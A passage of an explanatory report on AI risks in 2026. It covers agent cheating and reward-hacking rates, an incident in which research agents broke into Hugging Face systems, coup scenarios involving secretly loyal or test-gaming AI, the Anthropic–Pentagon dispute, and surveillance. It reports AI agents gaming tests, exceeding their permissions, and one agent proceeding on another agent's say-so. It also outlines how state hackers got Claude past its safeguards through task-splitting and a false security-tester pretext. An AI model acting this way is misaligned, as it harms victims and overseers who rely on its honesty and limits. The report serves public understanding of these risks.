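|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. It also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot among the worst. Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap far too wide to be chance. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

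OpenAI had both the best score and the worst known incident. This could mean the company fixed much of the problem between July and November. But Gray Swan's test covers finished models doing everyday work, while the main intruder at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model taking a hacking test. A low score on everyday work does not guarantee good behaviour on a hacking test.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a test closer to the July incident. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it gave an earlier version of Astra hacking tests in a fully simulated world, with the model's protective filters turned off. That version attacked targets outside the test more often than two older OpenAI models had. Astra may have improved between that version and the one Gray Swan tested, or it may behave well at ordinary work and badly on hacking tests.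 These two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Scores for single agents may also understate how often agents cheat in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

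Even a very low rate of cheating will probably produce some cheaters in a large group. If 700 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, five or six would cheat on average, and the chance that none would is about 0.4%. If the other agents can see them cheat, many more may follow. OpenAI observed something similar in July, when agents took up goals from one another. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that it had no permission, until another agent told it to go ahead.

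### Likelihood and severity

In 2025, Stix and colleagues described mostly hypothetical ways that internal deployment could go wrong. By the end of summer 2026, three leading developers had reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. More such break-ins are likely unless developers have since changed their practices a great deal.

Any particular run is still very unlikely to go badly wrong. Altman said in September that the Hugging Face incident was the most severe event OpenAI had seen, and by then the company was reviewing billions of runs. But a developer that runs billions of agents can expect some very rare events to occur.

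The evidence about severity is much weaker. Two of the three steps to catastrophe described earlier have now happened. Agents attempted something harmful and their developer missed it, although the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to cause destruction. The third step, damage spreading beyond repair, did not happen. Hugging Face expelled the agents within days, and OpenAI locked away the research model.

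The July damage may overstate the danger of ordinary use, because OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, set tasks that its models had never solved, and let the agents work on them for an unusually long time. Developers can change all three conditions. The Medicare case is a partial counterexample, because that agent had an everyday research task, though it also lacked the usual safeguards.

The damage may also understate how dangerous the incident was. The agents had administrator access and working credentials, which they could have used to do far more harm than copying files, but they were only looking for test answers. Hugging Face is an AI company with a capable security team, and a hospital or small supplier might have taken much longer to notice them.

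Nobody knows how far agents with that access could go if they were trying to cause damage or avoid being shut down. When Amodei warns of a catastrophic swarm, he assumes that the agents will be more capable and that their victims will be unable to stop them. No incident so far has tested either assumption. Worse incidents than the known ones may already have happened. OpenAI said in September that its review would take months, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

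## Could a few people use AI to take power?

Taking over a country has always required many soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, so that a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

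Nobody could have taken power with the AI that existed in April 2025, when "AI-Enabled Coups" was published. The paper is about future systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible by 2030 or 2035. AI has become much better at hacking since the paper came out, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face, but armies still consist of people.

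### What keeps power spread out today

Power is already unequal, but many people and institutions still share it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Davidson and colleagues report more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. But mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter struggles to recruit the first few officers.

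A coup would not automatically amount to extreme power concentration. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Their definition of the extreme case has three parts:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
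- The group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The new order entrenches and reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A general has not entrenched his power if rival officers overthrow him after a month, and a company can earn a fortune without disempowering the majority if elections carry on as before.

AI could make the biggest difference by helping rulers keep power. Dictators can lose power when they grow old, quarrel with their generals or lose wars to stronger neighbours. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI could replace the generals, that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could hold off the neighbours, and that AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. People might also lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power, if AI takes over the work they are needed for.

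### Loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person even against the law or the institution it works for. They worry about this most in armies. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for weapons that follow the commander's orders. Existing military AI only follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to its human operators. To refuse an unlawful order, a weapon would have to judge what was lawful, perhaps while a president and a court disagreed. Commanders may not trust a machine to make that judgment, and in a war they may not wait for a better design.

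The OpenAI agent held back at Hugging Face only until another agent told it to go ahead, which is a small warning that AI systems may not refuse firmly. Although developers can train models to refuse more firmly, soldiers who gave way as easily as this agent did would be poor protection against a coup.

### Secretly loyal to somebody else

A secretly loyal AI system would, like a human spy, appear to serve its owner while working for another person. Davidson and colleagues think the chief executive of a leading AI company would be best placed to create one, especially once AI does the company's research. The chief executive could order the company's AI to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successor. An army might eventually buy a later version. By then the loyalty could be several generations old, and the company's AI could have put great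 effort into getting the product through the army's tests.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, so this idea has some experimental support. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues described such deception as basic and easy to discover. They thought anyone trying to give a major model a hidden loyalty would find it very hard to hide this from colleagues. Detection methods will also improve. The danger grows if one company's AI gets so far ahead that outside auditors cannot keep up, or if the company does not let them examine its training data and the model's internals.

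### Exclusive access

A plotter might not need loyal weapons if nobody else had comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways access to the strongest models could narrow to a few people. First, the number of frontier developers could shrink because training costs keep rising, faster research lets the leader pull away, or a government merges the companies into one national project. Second, access could narrow inside a developer. Staff would lose access to the strongest models as these became more dangerous, and might lose their jobs as AI took over the research. Meanwhile, the chief executive could demand unrestricted use without monitoring.

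Some of this has already begun, since developers use their best models before the public can, and Anthropic's pause on general releases lengthens that period. Full control by a handful of executives is much further off because frontier companies still rely on large human staffs, who would notice much of what those executives did.

Exclusive access could matter so much because an AI workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have hardware for about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains by then, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working around the clock. Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end more plausible.

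These dangers reinforce one another. An AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive can build hidden loyalties into its successors, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find.

### Six paths to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four paths that rely on military AI and two that update older methods.

| Path | What has to exist first | How the plotter takes power |
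|---|---|---|
| Flawed command | Autonomous weapons in wide military use, designed to obey one person | A head of state or general gives the order |
| Hidden loyalty | Autonomous weapons in wide military use, with a loyalty that nobody has found | An outsider, such as a company executive, gives the order |
| Hacking | Autonomous weapons in wide military use, and a plotter with far better hacking AI than the defenders | The plotter disables some weapons and takes control of others |
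| Secret army | AI and robots that can design and make weapons without human workers | The plotter builds a private force and attacks |
| Executive takeover | Loyal AI in government, or exclusive access to the best AI advice | An elected leader removes one check after another |
| Military coup with AI help | An AI adviser that most officers rely on | The adviser tells every unit that the coup has already succeeded |

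An executive takeover could come earliest, because it needs no robot soldiers. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour could let a leader watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. This would extend governments' existing use of AI in administration and defence. If the leader also replaced election officials with AI, no human official would be left to refuse an order to change the vote count.

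AI could also weaken the check that comes from governments' reliance on their citizens' taxes. Davidson and colleagues compare AI to oil, which can make governments less accountable by giving them another source of revenue. A government that got most of its income from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

### How a company could overpower a state

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts by noting that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. People will likewise need AI to patch the software flaws that AI finds, spot the fraud that AI commits and filter the propaganda that AI writes. This works as long as defenders can get AI about as good as the attacker's. If one company's AI became vastly better than everyone else's, only that company's AI could adequately protect against it.

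The army and the police would then depend on one supplier. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be controlled by double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI to anyone and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Cotra argues that the few months separating the leading companies could be enough for such dominance if AI speeds up AI research, because the same lead in calendar time would become a much larger lead in ability. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI makes research ten times faster. In the three months a rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at normal speed. Once the rival speeds up too, it is still three months behind on the calendar, but two and a half years of normal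 progress behind in ability. If the leader's research keeps getting faster, the gap widens further.

| Lead on the calendar | Worth at normal speed | Worth at 3 times normal speed | Worth at 10 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | About 5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is roughly two and a half years older than the models that shared first place in October 2026. A government using GPT-4o would have little hope of defending its networks against an attacker using the newer models.

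The calculation shows how large a gap could become if research ran ten times faster, but it is not evidence that research will ever run that fast. It also measures only progress in AI research, so a company two and a half years ahead in AI would not automatically have two and a half years' worth of extra factories or weapons.

### What the 23% estimate means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, ran the post in its newsletter on 26 November 2026.

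Heads of government are involved in most of that risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to about 8%. The author puts the figure that low mainly because a company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and be able to block it.

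The wording is unclear, but the 8% probably excludes alliances between a company and a head of government, since a company in such an alliance would not have to get past its government in the same way. If so, company leaders are involved in more than 8 of the 23 percentage points, because they also take part in the alliances, and the estimate is less reassuring about companies than the 8% suggests.

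The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption has to lower the figure. The author also warns that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no new evidence.

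The 23% also depends on both assumptions coming true, so it is not a forecast for the years to 2030. Someone who gives a 10% chance that both come true by 2030, and thinks an early arrival would not change the odds of a takeover, would get 2.3%, and some of that would be takeovers that succeed only after 2030. However, the estimate counts only control over the whole of humanity's future. It would exclude a president who used AI to cancel elections in one country while other countries stayed independent, although most people would call that a catastrophe.

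Agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their judgments are not independent. Hadshar co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, and commented on drafts for Stead and Hobbs. The writers are careful, but they are thinking about the same scenarios together.

There is very little evidence about motive. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize power. They suspect that many would try only if an easy opportunity came up. If they are right, the risk depends heavily on whether such opportunities arise.

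### Rival companies

Rivals are the most visible obstacle to a takeover by one company. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in October, with Google close behind. Although OpenAI's pretraining had improved faster since February, its public models were still not clearly ahead of Anthropic's. As long as the companies stay this close, governments can buy comparable AI from another supplier and use it to check one they suspect.

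Companies with equally capable public models could still have a gap between their private ones, and if progress were ten times faster than normal, a two-week lead would equal about five months of progress at normal speed. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would directly reduce the lead, but an outside body would have to verify compliance. It is less clear whether having several equal rivals would make the world safer overall, because a close race also leaves less time for safety work.

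Ordinary citizens could gain from AI too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, sketches a future in which people use AI agents to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, work that used to take time and expertise. This scenario depends on knowledge spreading easily and roughly equally, which would no longer hold if a plotter had exclusive access to much stronger AI. It is a good reason to keep access broad, but it offers little reassurance if access narrows.

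### A government that notices

The US government has broad legal powers it could use if an American company grew too powerful. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) explains that the federal government can take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, the government takes control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each by paying the shareholders $200 million. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when Porcaro wrote, but he thinks the government might be able to pay much less.

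A state will find it harder to use such powers against a company it needs. Freedman (2026), in *Sovereignty for sale*, gives the example of SpaceX, which controls two thirds of the satellites in low Earth orbit. Its founder, Elon Musk, has restricted both Russian and Ukrainian use of its Starlink network during their war. The American government also depends on SpaceX, but Freedman thinks it could, unlike a foreign government, force the company to comply if it had to, because SpaceX is American. An AI company that ran the army's own systems might be harder to coerce than a satellite operator.

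The government also has to notice in time. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2025 that no law required companies to disclose how capable their internal models were, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. Disclosure can be slow even when nobody is plotting. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare incident 83 days after it happened. If research were running at ten times its normal speed, it would make more than two years of normal progress in that time.

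If a government seizes the leading company to stop it from taking power, the head of government may gain exclusive access to the best AI. A reader called Linch commented under Cotra's post that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and would bring its own risks of concentrated power.

### Slow progress

If AI makes research only one and a half times faster, a three-month lead amounts to four and a half months of research at the old pace, and Cotra's argument is much weaker. Rivals would catch up, and governments would have years to write rules and test military systems. Amodei, who expects fast progress, thinks AI cannot yet build its successors without human involvement. Faster research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI cannot produce just by thinking faster.

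Armies also buy equipment slowly, which should delay the paths that depend on autonomous weapons, unless a war speeds up purchasing. Slow AI progress would do less to prevent an executive takeover, because a leader who removes checks one at a time needs only AI good enough to replace the officials who might object, not a sudden jump in ability.

### Chips, factories and unreliable agents

AI companies depend on hardware that other companies make and often own. Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing power. If people at an AI company that rents its computers plotted to take power, the owner could cut off their access within hours of finding out. Google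 is in a stronger position because it trains frontier models and owns its data centres, but it still depends on other companies for new chips.

This dependence makes the secret army especially hard to build. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive uses them to make drones. Neighbours, suppliers, banks and tax inspectors would see most of this activity long before the company made any drones. A plotter who hacks an army's existing weapons needs no factories, but has to wait until the army has automated enough of those weapons.

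Plotters would need reliable AI as well. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI did not know which websites its agents were visiting, and agents like those would be dangerous to use in a secret plan. Poor control therefore makes accidents more likely and deliberate coups somewhat harder. But it would not protect anyone from AI that only pretended to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using AI like that might succeed at first, until the AI took power from the plotters.

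Most of these obstacles would be easier for a head of government to overcome than for a chief executive. A head of government already commands an army and police force, can order companies to cooperate, and can present a large data centre or drone factory as national defence. Judges, legislators, officials and soldiers can still resist as long as the government needs people to do those jobs.

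## What dangers come from governments?

A government can do great harm with AI even if nobody in it is plotting a coup. It can build frontier models itself, or buy or commandeer companies' models. It can use them against its own people or other countries, and race a rival state to get better ones.

### Building in secret

A state laboratory could hide its accidents more easily than a company can. A wiki moderator, Hugging Face's staff and independent researchers helped expose what OpenAI's agents were doing in 2026. A military laboratory could classify similar events, leaving the government to investigate itself.

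Governments built none of the leading models in late 2026, so the evidence about the dangers they pose comes from older technologies. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. Democracies have lost control of secret work too. The US National Security Agency developed a hacking tool called EternalBlue, which an unknown group published in April 2017. A month later other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

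Neither case shows that a state would build AI less carefully than a company. A state doesn't have to rush a product to market and can spend heavily on security. But its mistakes could stay hidden longer, and outsiders could still get its most dangerous tools.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys AI can press the seller to remove limits on how the AI is used, and punish a seller that refuses. The best evidence is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

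According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024 and later received special versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks these models to do, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the military has it. Anthropic could therefore rely only on its contract to enforce its ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

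In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people but lack the analysts to combine them. With AI, the agency could legally turn those records into a detailed file on each person.

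The Pentagon replied that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also worried that Anthropic might disable its software, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

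The two sides were closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides disagreed mainly over who would decide doubtful cases and whether the Pentagon had to bind itself in a contract.

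On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

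Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out. He threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted he should not have rushed. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the government could obtain, because a supplier's conditions have much less force when its rivals don't insist on them too.

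### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
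| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |

The appeals court said it did not dispute the California ruling on what the older law means, but the two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive.

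In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She pointed out that Hegseth had just threatened to declare the company essential to national security, which makes little sense if he thought it was a saboteur. The day after the designation was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies were soon working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

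The appeals court majority found the Pentagon's worry reasonable even without a back door, because Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and the military will need new versions. The court also said that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

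Her warning matters beyond this case because other companies can now estimate what a refusal might cost them. In California, Anthropic gave evidence that the measures there could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former US officials of both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law stays in force in the meantime.

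By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, which had helped analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The technology chief of Palantir, the contractor that runs Maven, said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon did have other suppliers. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

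### Should a government take over frontier development?

If the US government had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have remained privately owned but had to follow government orders. A government could go further and nationalise the leading developers or merge them into one national project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could protect the most powerful models from foreign spies, and that weapons this important belong under a military chain of command with constitutional checks. Anthropic's worries about the security of its model weights partly support his first argument. A single project would also end the race between American companies, so nobody would have to skip safety tests to beat a domestic rival.

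*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues against merging Western projects into one, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. A merger also might not ease the race with China, since the Chinese government could treat a national project as a weapons programme and speed up its own. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies.

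A government that owns the industry may regulate it badly. From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's nuclear programme, and it later both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because promoting the industry conflicted with regulating it.

Nationalisation would also remove independent companies that can refuse government demands. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier, but its lawsuit made officials' emails and memos public and put their reasons before a judge. The head of a state laboratory who objected to an order could resign, but would find it much harder to sue the government.

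Nationalisation could help a good deal against foreign theft or a reckless race between companies, but it would give the best models to a head of government who wanted to seize power. The choice therefore depends on which danger is greater. A government can get some of the benefits without ownership, for instance by setting security standards for private developers and inspecting them.

### Spying with somebody else's model

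States can also pose as ordinary customers, under false names, to use a foreign company's model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

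The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security company doing legitimate tests. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group succeeded against a small number of its targets.

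Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned the victims. It did not publish the technical traces that outside investigators would need to check its account, so the link to China rests on the company's word.

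If the account is right, a state with capable hackers still found an American commercial model worth using. AI let a few people do work that would normally take a team, which matters even to a rich state because skilled hackers are scarce. But using Anthropic's model also exposed the operation to the company, which a state could avoid by running its own model or one it had downloaded.

### Watching a whole population

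Surveillance used to require many people. Page gives the example of East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. At the same ratio, China would need more than 23 million employees and informants for its 1.4 billion people. AI agents could read messages and listen to calls at a small fraction of the cost, and they have no relatives or friends among the people they watch.

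China already uses AI for political control. Page cites *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Beraja and colleagues, which found that unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition technology. It also found that the purchases reduced unrest, since weather that makes protests more likely had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. Local officials can't control the weather, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of places.

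AI may be less useful to dictators than this suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that surveillance can frighten people and help a regime find its opponents, at least in the short run. But they doubt that it can reliably predict who will become a threat. Any such system needs a threshold for calling somebody risky. If the threshold is low, the system flags innocent people and creates resentment, but raising it too far lets real opponents go undetected.

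The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning protests, and that the government can choose between two settings.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | About 100,000 (1%) | About 1,000 (0.01%) |
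| Share of flagged people who are organisers | About 1% | About 33% |

With the low threshold, the police catch nearly every organiser but have to deal with 100 innocent people for each organiser they catch, while the high threshold leaves half the organisers free.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering cannot remove this choice, because people adapt. Chinese citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats, and local officials manipulate the figures they send to Beijing. The two researchers call the result "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control, provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens it. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation.

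In this example, a regime misjudged how much control people would accept. But it is weaker evidence about prediction by AI, because officials enforcing lockdowns caused much of the anger. The regime also survived, although the protests helped to end a policy.

Newer AI could also make the choice easier. The Stasi could never have investigated 100,000 suspects closely, but AI agents could. If a second check cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 99% of the organisers, the police would be left with about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. Real checks would do worse, because an organiser who has learned to look harmless to one system will often fool the next. Still, AI would help the regime most with close investigation, which was once too expensive. A ruler may also care little about wrongly accused people if their punishment frightens everyone else.

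So AI will probably not give dictators a dependable way to pick out future rebels, but it can still make organised opposition much harder.

### AI in war

The US military already uses general-purpose AI in combat operations. In March 2026 it was still using Anthropic's products in Iran, more than two weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

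How much protection human approval gives depends on how much time and information the people approving targets have. An officer who must approve 200 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the AI also wrote the summary the officer reads, the officer has little chance of catching its mistakes. Removing the human entirely would save time, and an army that expects its enemy to do so will be tempted to do it first.

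### Racing a rival

A government that fears a rival will accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it is deciding whether to delay a model six months for safety tests. It believes the delay would raise its chance of falling behind the rival by 20 percentage points, and it considers falling behind half as bad as an AI disaster. It will skip the tests unless it expects them to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 10 points.

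Now suppose the government has overestimated its rival, and the delay would actually raise the chance of falling behind by only 4 points. Tests that reduced the chance of disaster by 5 points would be worth the wait, but the government will still skip them. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles although the United States was ahead.

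States find this problem harder to escape than companies do. No court can enforce an agreement between the US and China, and satellite photos of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

The American lead is also short. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading public models in early December 2026. If that is close to the true gap, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, assuming all other American developers paused too and Chinese developers did not. American officials who fear China therefore have a reason to dislike long pauses.

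It is harder to prove that this fear has already made governments less careful. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for military AI required the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". This shows that the military is impatient with suppliers' limits, though not necessarily because of China. War can also weaken outside checks. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

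The American and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. Axios reported that they agreed to a dialogue on AI in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

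On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

Without a text of the agreement, nobody can tell what the United States and China promised. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A drone that chose and attacked one vehicle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, while the hurried officer with 200 targets might satisfy both.

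Bessent also described the understanding as separate from the competition over AI. Even if both countries keep to it, it won't slow the development of more capable models. A promise about weapons could still be a modest but useful first step, since neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Both also have an interest in not losing control of AI, which could support a broader agreement if they could check each other's compliance.

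### Elected governments as a check

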